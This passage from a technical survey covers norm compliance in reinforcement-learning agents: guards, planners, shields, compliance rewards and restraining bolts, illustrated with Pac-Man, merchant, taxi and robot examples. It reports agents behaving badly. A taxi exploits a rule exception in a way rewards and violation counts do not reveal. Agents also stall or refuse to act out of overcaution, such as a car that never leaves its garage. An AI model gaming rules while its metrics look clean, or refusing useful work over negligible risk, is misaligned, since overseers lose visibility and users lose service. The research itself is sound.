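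6. The agent carries out the first action and the planner starts again from the new state, so the plans gradually extend further into the run.

If the worst case contains no violation, the fix is "strict". Adam and Eiter also define a version that subtracts the penalties from the expected reward, and they use it in all their experiments so that the agent doesn't get stuck when no strict fix exists.

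The worst-case rule is more cautious than counting expected violations, but it can reduce compliance. Suppose the robot's road has one narrow stretch where cars are parked on 1% of days. The expected number of violations is 0.01 for the road and 1 for the lawn. In the worst case, both routes have one violation, so the robot takes the lawn for its higher reward and breaks a norm every day instead of on 1% of days.

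The weights on violations matter too. Adam and Eiter penalized earlier violations more heavily to discourage the agent from breaking a norm immediately. At the fork with k = 1, this weighting has the same effect as discounting later violations and can bring back the 3-point loss that the longer horizon was meant to remove.

### What the longer plans achieved

Adam and Eiter point out that a horizon of 1 amounts to Neufeld's guard, provided the planner can see far enough around the agent. Their results therefore show the effect of looking more than one step ahead.

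In their Gardener game, an agent crosses a grid to a target cell and must not kill anything on the way. Plants stay put, while frogs move at random. The largest grids had 100 by 100 cells, a quarter of them walls. To save time, the planner considered only a window around the agent. These are the results with a radius of 5 cells:

| Horizon | Kills, plants only | Time per step | Kills, plants and frogs | Time per step |
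|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 11.2 | 0 ms | 6.80 | 47 ms |
| 1 | 6.0 | 268 ms | 3.02 | 424 ms |
| 2 | 5.3 | 270 ms | 2.62 | 508 ms |
| 4 | 3.5 | 283 ms | 1.66 | 1,424 ms |
| 6 | 2.7 | 411 ms | 1.68 | 6,528 ms |

With plants only, looking six steps ahead instead of one cut kills by more than half and took about 1.5 times the computation. With frogs, a horizon of 6 took over four times as long as a horizon of 4 and prevented no more kills. At horizon 6, the planner also needed almost 55 seconds to start up, which is too long for many machines that have to act immediately. A longer horizon doesn't help if the window is too small. With a radius of 3, plants-only kills stayed at 3.5 when the horizon rose from 4 to 6. Carrying out two actions of each plan before planning again roughly halved the time per step and, at horizon 6, raised plants-only kills only from 2.7 to 3.1.

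The Pac-Man tests also report rewards, so they bear directly on avoidable loss. The largest maze measured 28 by 27 cells and had four ghosts. Over 1,000 games under the vegan norm, again with a radius of 5, the agent that had learned to hunt ghosts did as follows:

| Horizon | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 81% | 2,581 | 2.28 |
| 1 | 78% | 2,023 | 0.09 |
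| 2 | 83% | 2,126 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 85% | 2,156 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 88% | 2,212 | 0.03 |

The agent at horizon 6 ate fewer ghosts than the agent at horizon 1 and scored 189 points more, so at least 189 points of the one-step agent's loss were avoidable. Following the norm accounts for at most 369 points of the drop from 2,581. The rise of 10 percentage points in wins is about six times its standard error. Some of the gain may come from ranking, because the ranking of longer plans also includes the policy's preferences at later steps.

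The benefit of planning further ahead depended on the maze and the norm. In the medium maze, which has two ghosts, vegan Pac-Man's win rate rose from 91% to 95%. Under the vegetarian norm in the same maze, Pac-Man ate no forbidden ghosts even at horizon 1, and longer plans slightly lowered its score. Planning took at most 54 milliseconds on average.

Adam and Eiter also tried the planner on a network router that stores copies of popular content. The existing policy discarded whatever users had requested least recently. One norm forbade keeping low-priority content for more than 10 time steps, and another forbade deleting high-priority content less than 20 steps old. Over five simulated scenarios with a horizon of 3, low-priority violations fell from 5,290 to 370 and high-priority ones from 287 to 88. Requests that the router could answer from its store fell only from 25 to 24. All 88 remaining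 high-priority violations came from one scenario, in which so much high-priority content arrived that the router had to delete some of it. These results support the planner, but without a run at horizon 1 for comparison, they provide little evidence about how far ahead it should look.

### Teaching the fixes to a network

A planner that corrects a finished policy has to keep correcting it. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) instead builds policy fixes into deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. The name stands for on-the-fly teaching of ethical norms.

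Neufeld and colleagues set out the results for a small Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 cells, alongside those for a network whose moves the planner only corrects:

| Norm | Method | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Policy fixes | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Vegan | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Vegetarian | Policy fixes | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |
| Vegetarian | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |

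Training the network on the planner's fixes improved every figure. The largest gain was under the vegetarian norm, where wins rose by 14 percentage points. The figures probably improved because the network stops choosing moves that the planner will overrule, as it does when retrained under a guard. However, the designer can no longer leave the policy untouched, and the planning makes each training step considerably slower.

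### What the planner needs to be told

Both methods need an abstract model of the environment. For Pac-Man, someone has to write down how ghosts can move, where the walls are and what happens when two figures meet. Guards that look further ahead are therefore less simple than the one-step guard.

The plans also leave out whatever the model leaves out. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, studied an agent that slides across a frozen lake, avoids holes and shares the ice with a second moving figure. The planner assumed that each move had a fixed result, although the ice was slippery, and it had no information about how the other figure moved. Planning sped up learning, and the agents learned norms about fixed features of the lake. Norms about changing features and contrary-to-duty obligations were much harder to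 learn.

Neufeld and colleagues point out a second restriction. Policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL handle only maintenance obligations, which require the agent to comply at every moment, such as "stay out of dangerous areas". They don't handle deadlines such as "reach the market before sunset". Even if a designer added deadlines to the program, the planner's horizon would have to be long enough to include them. If sunset is at step 10 and the merchant's last safe departure is at step 4, the planner would need a horizon of 7 at the moment of departure. With a horizon of 6, it would still count no violations for waiting and one for setting off.

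### Shields

With a shield, the designer looks ahead before the run starts. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method. The designer first marks as unsafe every state in which the agent has broken the rule. The designer then marks every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, and repeats this step until no new states qualify. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent out of marked states however the environment behaves.

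On the one-way private road, such a shield blocks the approach at the junction, as a perfect safety filter would. It would do so even if the trap were 2,000 steps away, because it looks far enough ahead without designers having to choose a horizon. Computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. Designers can also leave out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination.

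This kind of shield works only if there is a route without violations, so no action meets its requirements at the fork with one or more narrow stretches. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the requirements in such cases.

Probabilistic shields do this by tolerating some risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a horizon h and a risk limit θ. The shield permits an action if the agent can then get through the next h steps safely with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action meets that standard, it permits the safest action and any others within a margin κ of it.

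This fallback solves the fork problem but does not count violations. At a horizon of 3 or more, the robot cannot avoid a violation on either the lawn or the road with k = 2, so the shield permits both and the robot takes the lawn. The robot would still take the lawn if crossing it broke five norms and the road broke only one, because the shield would treat the two as equal. A planner that counts violations is better suited to norms that an agent sometimes has to break.

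### When a shield is too strict

A shield with absolute guarantees treats an improbable event like a likely one. If there is any chance of parked cars on a road and a detour avoids that risk, the shield blocks the road, even if the detour takes 500 steps. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) notes that such a shield may block most actions.

A shield that tolerates some risk blocks fewer actions, but how many fewer depends on the risk limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests limits of 1% and 0.1% on a slippery cliff beside lava, where the limit determines how far the agent must stay from the edge. A stricter limit can therefore block a narrow path entirely.

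The designer has to set the risk limit and the horizon together, because a longer horizon makes the same limit stricter. Suppose each step on a long one-way road carries an unavoidable 0.1% risk. The total risk is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200, so a shield with a 10% limit permits the road at the shorter horizon and blocks it at the longer one. Over an unlimited horizon, even tiny risks at each step add up to near certainty, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that the shield then becomes almost as conservative as one with absolute guarantees.

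Uncertainty about the model can make a shield even more cautious. Brorholt and colleagues estimate a range for each probability while the agent learns. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a "robust" shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" one uses 10% and permits it. The researchers calculate some of these ranges with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) after n observations, where δ is the accepted chance of error. If taking a road breaks a norm on 10% of trips and δ = 0.05, the margin after 100 trips is 13.6 percentage points. With the same 20% limit, the robust shield therefore uses 23.6% and blocks the road. The upper estimate falls to 20% after 185 trips.

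The robot can collect those observations only by using the road. If a clean detour exists, a robust shield may block the road from the beginning, in which case its estimate never improves. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their shield adapts as data come in, and they consider using optimistic estimates to let the agent explore, which increases the risk early on. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model because it learns to estimate the risk directly, so its guarantee is only as good as that estimate. Its theoretical results focus on deterministic environments.

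Better data cannot remove all of the strictness. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two districts, each with a clean route and a shortcut that always breaks the rule, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one district breaks the rule half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both breaks the rule every time. The shield observes only the district where the robot is, so it cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other. If it permits both shortcuts, it cannot guarantee the limit, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a safe policy.

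One remedy is to decide in advance which risks to allow. The shield starts with only the safest actions and adds choices from the agent's logs, one at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In experiments, this shield was much more permissive than others with the same guarantee. However, a useless risk added early can use up the allowance for a useful one. The method may also need a large log.

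### Weighing penalties against the goal

Neither a longer horizon nor a shield helps when an agent can comply with its norms by doing nothing. In Neufeld and van Berkel's hurricane test, an empty taxi in a shelter breaks no norms if it stays there during the storm and at least one if it leaves, so it still waits when it looks further ahead.

The planner in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* instead considers only plans that reach the goal, and prefers those with the smallest total penalty for broken rules. This suits high-stakes tasks such as rescue work, where every successful plan may break a rule. If the robot's only way to the door were across the lawn, this planner would send it across, while a fewest-violation guard would let it wait outside indefinitely if waiting broke no rules.

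The designer writes each rule in a policy language and attaches a penalty to it. A translator turns the rules into an answer-set program, which can also report which rules a plan breaks and what each breach costs. An example with a self-driving car uses penalties from 1 to 3 points. Exceeding a 45 mph limit by 7 mph costs 1 point, exceeding it by 20 mph costs 3, and so does driving on while pedestrians are crossing. An earlier version of the framework had a "risky" mode for emergencies that looked only at the length of a plan, so it ranked these three equally:

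| Plan | Rules broken | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Drive past crossing pedestrians, then through a green light | 1 | 3 |
| Enter a no-entry street, then drive at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone | 2 | 6 |
| Enter a no-entry street, then drive at 45 mph | 1 | 3 |

Penalties rule out the second plan, but in this case so would a simple count of broken rules. The penalties also leave a tie between endangering pedestrians and entering a no-entry street, because both are at the top of the three-point scale. That scale is only an illustration, and the framework later refines the penalty for endangering pedestrians. In tests on the traffic example, the framework chose better driving speeds than its earlier version and avoided actions that could harm people.

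The planner works from a full description of the domain and has no learned policy. A designer who wants to combine it with a trained agent would still have to decide how many penalty points equal one unit of reward.

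## Teaching the agent the norms during training

Most lookahead planners and shields need someone to write a model of the environment. Norm-guided reinforcement learning does not, because the agent learns during training which actions lead to violations, just as it learns which lead to reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* introduced the method in 2022. It uses the same normative supervisor as the guard, but to grade the agent's actions during training rather than to remove actions from a trained agent's list.

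### A second reward

The agent keeps its ordinary reward for the task and gets a second one for compliance:

R_N(s,a) = −1 if action a breaks at least one norm in state s, and 0 if it breaks none

The agent learns a separate Q-value for each reward. The compliance Q-value, Q_N(s,a), is the expected discounted sum of these penalties if the agent takes action a now and complies as well as it can afterwards. The agent updates it with the usual Q-learning rule, using R_N as the reward.

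The highest possible value is 0, which means the agent can avoid every violation from here on. In each state, the agent chooses from the actions with the highest Q_N the one with the highest task Q-value. Like the guard, it puts compliance strictly before reward, but it measures compliance over the rest of the run.

At the delivery robot's fork with two narrow stretches (k = 2) and a discount factor of 0.9, Q_N is −1 for the lawn and −0.81 − 0.729 = −1.539 for the road, so the robot takes the lawn. On the one-way private road, the approach has a Q_N of −0.9 because a violation must follow one step later, while the detour has a Q_N of 0, so the car takes the detour. Retraining on the task reward alone solved neither problem. The designer also doesn't have to write a norm against entering a narrow stretch or a private road, because the agent learns to count the later penalty against the choice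 that led to it.

The task Q-values need the same correction as in retraining under a guard, but here the maximum is taken over the actions with the highest Q_N in the next state. Without this correction, the car in the two-way private road example would still set off for a road it won't use. Neither first step makes a violation unavoidable, so both have a Q_N of 0 and Q_N can't rule out the wrong one.

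### Why the size of the penalty does not matter

Suppose the designer makes the penalty −50 instead of −1. Every Q_N is then 50 times as large. At the fork, the lawn has −50 and the road −76.95, so the lawn still wins. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* proves this for any two negative penalties p and q. For every policy,

compliance value under p = (p/q) × compliance value under q

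The ratio p/q is positive, so a policy that is best under one penalty is best under the other.

The result depends on keeping the two rewards separate. If the designer instead deducted a penalty for each violation from a single reward, the size of the penalty would matter. With a clean road (k = 0) and no discounting, the robot would earn 8 minus the penalty for crossing the lawn and 5 for taking the road. It would cross the lawn if the penalty were 2 and stay on the road if it were 4. The penalty's size also matters in the weighted version of norm-guided learning, which multiplies Q_N by a weight and adds it to the task Q-value. Only the product of the weight and the penalty matters in that version, and it has to be large enough. The proof also assumes that every non-compliant action earns the same penalty.

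All the norms share one compliance reward, so in a finite environment with discounting, some policy always maximizes it. This is true even when the merchant must choose between avoiding danger and meeting the sunset deadline, where no action is best for both norms. But the shared reward may still not rank violations sensibly.

### The merchant who fights

The pacifist merchant is supposed to stay out of dangerous areas and to negotiate by unloading its goods if bandits attack it there. Neufeld trained the merchant with the method above, without a guard. It crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and went around the next, as it should, but it fought the bandits when they attacked instead of negotiating.

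The reward explains why:

| Action | R_N(s,a) | V(s,a) | Task Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1 | 2 | 9 |
| Unload | −1 | 1 | 4 |

Fighting breaks both norms and unloading breaks only the first, yet each earns −1. Both actions end the attack, so the same penalties follow and their Q_N values are equal. The task Q-values, assumed to be the same as for the guarded merchant, then favor fighting because it lets the merchant keep its goods. More training would not help, because the merchant has already learned what the reward encodes.

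The 2022 paper had already identified this weakness for contrary-to-duty obligations in general. In that version, the logic contributed to the problem because, when a norm required an unavailable action, the rule that the agent can take only one action at a time made every other action equally forbidden. For the merchant, Neufeld used the revised definition of a violation, under which the theorem prover finds two violations for fighting and one for unloading. The merchant still fought because the reward depends only on whether there was a violation, not on how many there were.

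### Violation counting

Neufeld's repair in 2024 was to keep the number and use it to break ties. The trained agent now chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N(s,a).
2. Of these, keep the actions with the lowest violation count V(s,a).
3. Of these, take the action with the highest task Q-value, choosing at random if several are equal.

Fighting and unloading tie in the first step, so both remain options for the merchant. The second step removes fighting, and the merchant unloads. In Neufeld's test, the merchant behaved as intended along the whole route. This fix needs no extra reasoning, because the prover's output for a state and action already includes the violation count.

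The agent has to compare long-run compliance, Q_N, first if it is ever to break a norm now to avoid breaking more later. If it started with the lowest V(s,a), it would be choosing from the fewest-violation guard's permitted set, and Q_N would only break ties. That would still keep the car off the one-way private road, because neither first move there breaks a norm and Q_N would then select the detour. But the agent would fail at the fork, because it would rule out the lawn before comparing what follows each option. The drawback of putting Q_N first is that the chosen action may break more norms at that moment than another available action would.

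### A map with four dangerous areas

To test this, Neufeld gave the merchant a new map with four dangerous areas instead of two. After crossing the first, the merchant can either enter the second and then avoid the rest, or go around the second and have to cross the other two. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area, and it unloaded whenever bandits attacked. It therefore crossed two dangerous areas instead of the three on the route that looked more cautious. A guard with a norm against entering dangerous areas would have sent it around the second area.

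Whether the merchant makes this choice depends on the discount factor, which Neufeld does not report. Suppose each crossing takes one step and the two later areas lie 5 and 10 steps beyond the choice. At a discount factor of 0.95, they count as 0.95⁵ + 0.95¹⁰ = 1.37 non-compliant steps, more than the one step in the second area, so the merchant enters it. At 0.9, they count as only 0.94, so the merchant would go round, and the same training method would produce the guard's mistake.

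One route on one map shows that the agent can learn to break a norm early in order to comply later, but not how often an agent will learn this, how much training a larger environment would take, or whether the agent would still learn it with a different random seed. The game also prevents an important failure, because every move has to bring the merchant closer to the market and it therefore can't comply by staying at home. When Pac-Man was free to stop, the agent that put the norm strictly first never left its starting position in the larger maze.

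### What the guarantee covers

The case for the three-step rule does not rest on the merchant alone. Neufeld proves that it minimizes the expected non-compliance count, which is

ENCC(π) = E[c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …]

where cₜ is 1 if the agent breaks any norm at step t and 0 if it breaks none. The proof is short. R_N is −1 exactly when cₜ is 1, so the policy with the highest compliance value has the lowest ENCC. The first step of the rule keeps only actions that lead to this value, and the later steps choose among those actions, so they can't make it worse.

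However, ENCC counts non-compliant steps rather than violations. Suppose the delivery robot can go through a courtyard, where a single step breaks five norms, or along a towpath, where two steps break one norm each. If the violations on both routes begin at step 3, the courtyard has the higher Q_N at any positive discount factor, so the robot breaks five norms instead of two. The second step of the rule, which counts violations, can't correct this because the first step has already removed the towpath.

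The tie-break would not help much if the first step ended in a tie. If a different towpath had only one non-compliant step, also at step 3, and that step broke one norm, the two routes would have the same Q_N. Neither route breaks a norm at the fork, so V(s,a) would be 0 for both, and the task Q-values would decide. If the courtyard were shorter, the robot would go that way and break five norms instead of one. The tie-break works for the merchant because the bandits are attacking at that moment, but it does not account for the size of later violations.

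The possible damage grows with n, the most norms that the agent can break in one step. The agent's total of broken norms is at most n times its number of non-compliant steps. Every other policy has at least as many non-compliant steps and breaks at least one norm in each. The agent therefore breaks at most n times as many norms as necessary, if broken norms and non-compliant steps are discounted in the same way. This means that the agent breaks as few norms as possible when there is only one norm. If there are thirty and the agent can break them all in one step, it could break thirty times the minimum. This would happen if it broke thirty norms in the courtyard but would have broken only one on the second towpath.

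Having many norms also makes the reward less informative. In the toy model where each norm forbids an action with probability 0.1, the chance that an action complies with all 30 norms is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The other 96% of actions all earn −1, whether they break one norm or eight, so the agent can learn very little from immediate penalties about which action is least bad.

### Counting norms in the reward

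A simple change removes the problem with the courtyard. The designer can make the reward the negative violation count:

R_N(s,a) = −V(s,a)

Q_N then estimates the number of norms the agent will break, with later violations discounted. It is 5 for the courtyard and 2 for the first towpath, so the robot takes the towpath. The merchant also unloads without a separate tie-break, because fighting immediately adds 2 violations and unloading adds 1. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) also adds up violations, but for a single decision instead of a whole run. It gives each norm a weight, and as long as the weights are positive, breaking both a norm and its contrary-to-duty obligation is worse than breaking the norm alone.

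Neufeld considered penalties that grow with the severity of the violation but was wary of them, because in complex environments it is hard to predict how the size of a penalty will affect behavior. That objection applies to weights the designer picks for each norm, and a plain count has none. The argument about penalty size also still holds, since multiplying every count by 50 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But a plain count brings back the problem of drafting. If the designer splits one norm into three, the training penalty for breaking it triples. The flat penalty stays the same however many times the designer has written the norm down, at least until the tie-break.

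With this reward, the designer should drop the old tie-break, which prefers the action with fewer immediate violations, because the total already includes the present step. At the fork with k = 1 and a discount factor of 1, the lawn and the road each lead to one violation in total. The tie-break would make the robot pick the road, which only postpones the violation and loses 3 points of reward. If the task Q-values decide instead, the robot takes the lawn.

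The table compares the rules at a discount factor of 1, assuming the courtyard route takes four steps and the towpath takes five. The number of broken norms is in brackets.

| Case | Guard | Norm-guided, 2022 | With violation counting, 2024 | Negative count, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, k = 2 | road, 5 (2) | lawn, 8 (1) | lawn, 8 (1) | lawn, 8 (1) |
| Fork, k = 1 | road, 5 (1) | lawn, 8 (1) | road, 5 (1) | lawn, 8 (1) |
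| One-way private road | private road, 7 (1) | detour, 5 (0) | detour, 5 (0) | detour, 5 (0) |
| Courtyard or first towpath | courtyard, 6 (5) | courtyard, 6 (5) | courtyard, 6 (5) | towpath, 5 (2) |
| Merchant under attack | unload | fight | unload | unload |

The rule in the last column keeps exactly the actions that minimize expected violations over the rest of the run, so its avoidable loss is 0 if the learned values are right and every run ends. Tasks that never end usually need a discount factor below 1 to keep the sums finite, which leaves some preference for later violations over earlier ones.

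Alcaraz trained a taxi on a reward of this kind, with −1 for each violated norm. The taxi had to collect a passenger on a 10-by-10 grid without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping illegally on the road. After 2 million learning steps, which took about 10 minutes, it broke no norms and earned 77 points out of a possible 79. The discount factor was 0.99 and runs lasted at most 60 steps, so two violations at the end of a run still counted slightly more than one at the start (2 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 1.09). A lawful route was always available, so the test does not show how the taxi would choose between routes with different numbers of violations.

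A second version of the task shows why a designer should not judge such an agent too early. One passenger stood where stopping was illegal and another stood at a parking spot. The taxi first learned to make the illegal pickup. Then it learned to avoid the violation, and its average reward fell because it hadn't yet found the other passenger. At that stage it would have looked overcautious, but with more training it found the legal pickup and reached the maximum of 140.5 points.

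The same taxi also learned to exploit an exception that let it speed in the evening without committing a violation. In that version it lost no points for waiting before a pickup, so it waited until evening to collect its passenger. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The violation count stayed at zero, so a designer who looked only at rewards and violations would have seen no problem.

### Near ties

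The guard compares whole numbers, so ties are common and exact. Learned Q-values are estimates, so two actions that lead to the same number of violations may get values of −0.998 and −0.999. A strict rule discards the second action, even if it would earn far more reward. Alcaraz notes that the tolerance margin also helps here, because the task Q-values then determine the choice between actions with almost equal compliance values.

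The margin has to be larger than the estimation error and much smaller than the penalty for a real violation. Small losses within the margin can also add up. If the agent accepts an action that is worse by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the expected number of violations may rise by one when the discount factor is 1. Neural networks and other approximations seldom give two actions exactly the same value, so they make near ties more common.

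### Keeping the guard switched on

Training doesn't remove every violation. Without a guard, the norm-trained agents in the miniature Pac-Man game still ate some ghosts, and they did best with a guard. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* therefore recommends using the two methods together, and Neufeld's dissertation reaches the same conclusion after a longer series of experiments.

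That advice suits Pac-Man better than the delivery robot. A guard catches violations that the agent commits because of poor estimates, while training keeps the agent out of traps that the guard can't detect in advance. But at the fork with k = 2, the guard would still block the lawn, and on the merchant's four-area map it would override the choice the agent learned in training. Before combining the methods, a designer should check whether more violations follow in the states where the guard overrides the norm-trained agent. If they do, the guard is blocking good paths.

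The guard should also be off during this kind of training, because an agent that never crosses the lawn can't learn that crossing it counts as only one violation. The agent learns about violations by committing them, so it should train in a simulator whenever real violations would do harm.

### What training costs

An agent that has learned a set of norms has to train again when the norms change, while a guarded agent does not. Some later methods reduce the need for retraining. Neufeld and colleagues support norm updates by treating each norm as its own objective. Alcaraz adds a switch for each norm to the agent's state, with the settings "on", "off" and "let the advisor decide", and changes the settings at random during training. An operator can change a norm's status after training, and in a test with the speeding norm the taxi adjusted its behavior correctly. This method still can't add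 a norm that was not part of the training. Each switch can also triple the number of states, so ten norms can multiply it by 59,049.

The agent's decisions also become harder to explain. After training, the Q-values hold only the expected penalties, not the norms behind them. If the agent does something that looks wrong, an investigator can run the supervisor on that state and action. If the supervisor finds no violation, the norm base or its translation may be too permissive, and the designer has to fix it and retrain. If it finds one, the investigator still doesn't know why the agent learned to commit it.

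Neufeld proposes a reporting module that restarts the supervisor only when the chosen action breaks a norm, and then records the violation count of every available action. This restores much of the guard's record with little extra computation. But when the report shows that another available action had fewer violations, readers can't tell whether the agent made a deliberate sacrifice or was badly trained, because the reason for a sacrifice lies in later states. Logging Q_N for each action next to its violation count would show whether the agent at least expected the action with fewer violations to turn out worse.

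Finally, the supervisor has to grade every step of training. The precomputed table of violation counts, which Neufeld calls a normative filter, cut the merchant's training time by about 99.5%, excluding the time needed to build the table. Including that time, the reduction is about 33% for 500 episodes and 89% for 3,000. The table saves time overall after roughly 330 episodes.

The table is small only if the norms mention few labels. The merchant's game has 38 labels, which would give 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, combinations. The pacifist norms mention only two of them, "in danger" and "attacked", so four combinations are enough. Each additional label doubles the number of combinations. If an agent has five actions and each run of the prover takes 1.1 milliseconds, the average in the vegan Pac-Man game, the table would take about 1.6 hours to compute for norms with 20 labels and about 68 days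 for norms with 30. Many combinations never occur, such as a cell that is both home and market, and Neufeld suggests leaving them out. A designer can also have each count computed and stored when the agent first needs it, so that the prover runs only for situations the agent meets.

The filter makes grading faster but doesn't extend it to more kinds of norms. Like the guard, norm-guided learning in this form can't handle deadlines, because it grades each state and action separately. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) instead attaches penalties to patterns of events over time, so the agent can learn from a missed deadline. Neufeld and colleagues note that most methods for teaching explicit norms store a table of values for every state and action, which restricts them to fairly small environments. They use neural networks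 to avoid this limit.

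## Setting priorities without making the agent overcautious

Norm-guided learning gives every norm the same importance and cannot handle deadlines. Normative restraining bolts remove both limits by giving each norm its own penalty.

### One penalty for each norm

De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), naming it after the device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*. It pays a learning agent extra reward for behavior that satisfies a formula in temporal logic. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues adapted it to norms by writing a formula for the pattern of events that breaks each one. The adapted version works as follows:

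1. A translator turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads the labels and the action at each step.
2. The agent's own state includes the current state of every automaton, so the agent can learn, for example, that a deadline is running.
3. When an automaton reaches its final state, the agent has broken that norm and loses the norm's penalty from its reward.
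4. The automaton resets so that it can detect the next violation.

If rᵢ is the penalty for norm i, the reward at each step is

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − (the sum of rᵢ over the norms the agent breaks at this step)

The automaton for the merchant's sunset norm starts when the merchant is at home. It stops if the merchant reaches the market, and it enters its final state if the sun sets first. With a penalty of 50, the merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

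The pacifist merchant lost 5 points for being in a dangerous area and another 120 if it failed to unload when attacked there. It therefore lost 125 points by fighting and only 5 by unloading, a difference that the single non-compliance penalty had hidden. As a result, it obeyed both norms as far as the map allowed. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to go around the second dangerous area, because after the first violation it would have counted as non-compliant for the rest of the run. Exceptions use a reward to cancel a penalty. The penalty for taking wood was 100 points, but taking it while carrying none also earned 100.

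Separate penalties limit how much reward the agent will give up to follow a norm, while the fewest-violation guard sets no limit. With a penalty of 4 points for crossing the lawn, the delivery robot will take a five-step road that breaks no norms, but not a seven-step one, because the lawn route is worth 8 − 4 = 4 points and the seven-step road only 3.

### Why rewarding compliance causes delay

The original restraining bolt would reward an agent for complying with norms, which can make the agent stall. An agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is false, so it keeps earning the reward for as long as the run continues. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason.

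The problem arises for a merchant who starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree further on. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it sells, and a norm forbids taking wood. Suppose the designer gives c points for every compliant step and the discount factor is 0.9. To make the merchant leave the tree alone, c has to be greater than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.1. But the merchant can also stay where it is and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, collecting c each time. Going to market earns more than this only if c is less than 60, so no value of c satisfies both conditions.

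If the designer instead penalizes the agent for taking wood, the penalty must still exceed 103.1, but it has no upper limit because the agent no longer earns anything by waiting.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

In 2024, the designers found suitable penalties by trial and error. With the ordered normative restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2025, the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm sets the penalties. The algorithm first computes the policies that would be best under some combination of penalties, then picks the one that follows the ranking. Finally, it uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the smallest penalties under which this policy beats all the others.

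The merchant had to reach the market by sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of danger. The penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for danger. The higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty, so the penalties can't be read as priorities. The deadline penalty is probably smaller because the reward for selling goods already draws the merchant to the market. Suppose that reaching the market through one dangerous area earns 30 points, and that a second dangerous area on the way offers 40 more. The danger penalty must exceed 40 to keep the merchant out of the second area. If it is 41, setting off is worth 30 − 41 = −11, so a deadline penalty of 12 is enough to make the merchant set off.

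With these penalties, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, although the second led to more resources. The calculation took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory, for two norms on a small map. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so five actions and only 20 states could give 95 trillion policies. The designer has to run the calculation only once, before training, and can later suspend a norm without repeating the most computationally demanding part.

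### The car that stays in the garage

A strict ranking can make an agent overcautious even if it plans perfectly. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues described a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. The car can drive its passenger to the destination or ignore the request and stay in the garage. If the garage is completely safe and driving carries any risk of collision, a strict ranking keeps the car in the garage.

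Suppose the trip is worth 10 points and driving carries a 20% risk of a collision. Driving leads to 0.2 expected collisions and parking to 0, so the car stays parked, which seems sensible. But the car also stays parked when the risk is 0.1% or one in a million, because driving still leads to more expected collisions than parking. The comparison ignores the value of the trip and the lower-ranked norms. If one of those norms required the car to take a patient to hospital, the car would break it for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a collision.

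To enforce this ordering with penalties, the designer would have to make the expected penalty larger than the 10 points for the trip. The penalty for a collision would therefore have to grow as the risk falls, exceeding 50 points at a risk of 20%, 10,000 at 0.1% and 10 million at one in a million.

A longer lookahead cannot help, because the car has already estimated the risk correctly. A fewest-violation guard would let the car leave the garage, since leaving breaks no norm at that moment. The parked car has an avoidable loss of 0, because every policy that leaves the garage has more expected violations, so a test based on avoidable loss would attribute the whole loss to the norms. The norm-first Pac-Man that never left its starting position may have been avoiding a similar risk.

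The same problem arises in moral theories in which some reasons always outweigh others. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such theories may become absurdly demanding or irrelevant to real decisions when the reasons apply only with some probability. The rule that keeps the car parked is too demanding in this way. Ignoring small risks would let the car move, but that requires a threshold, and risks that each fall below it can add up to a large one.

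### A score that allows trade-offs

Neufeld and colleagues keep separate penalties but give up the strict ordering. The designer defines a score for the behavior as a whole, and a program searches for the penalties that produce the highest-scoring agent. Their score is

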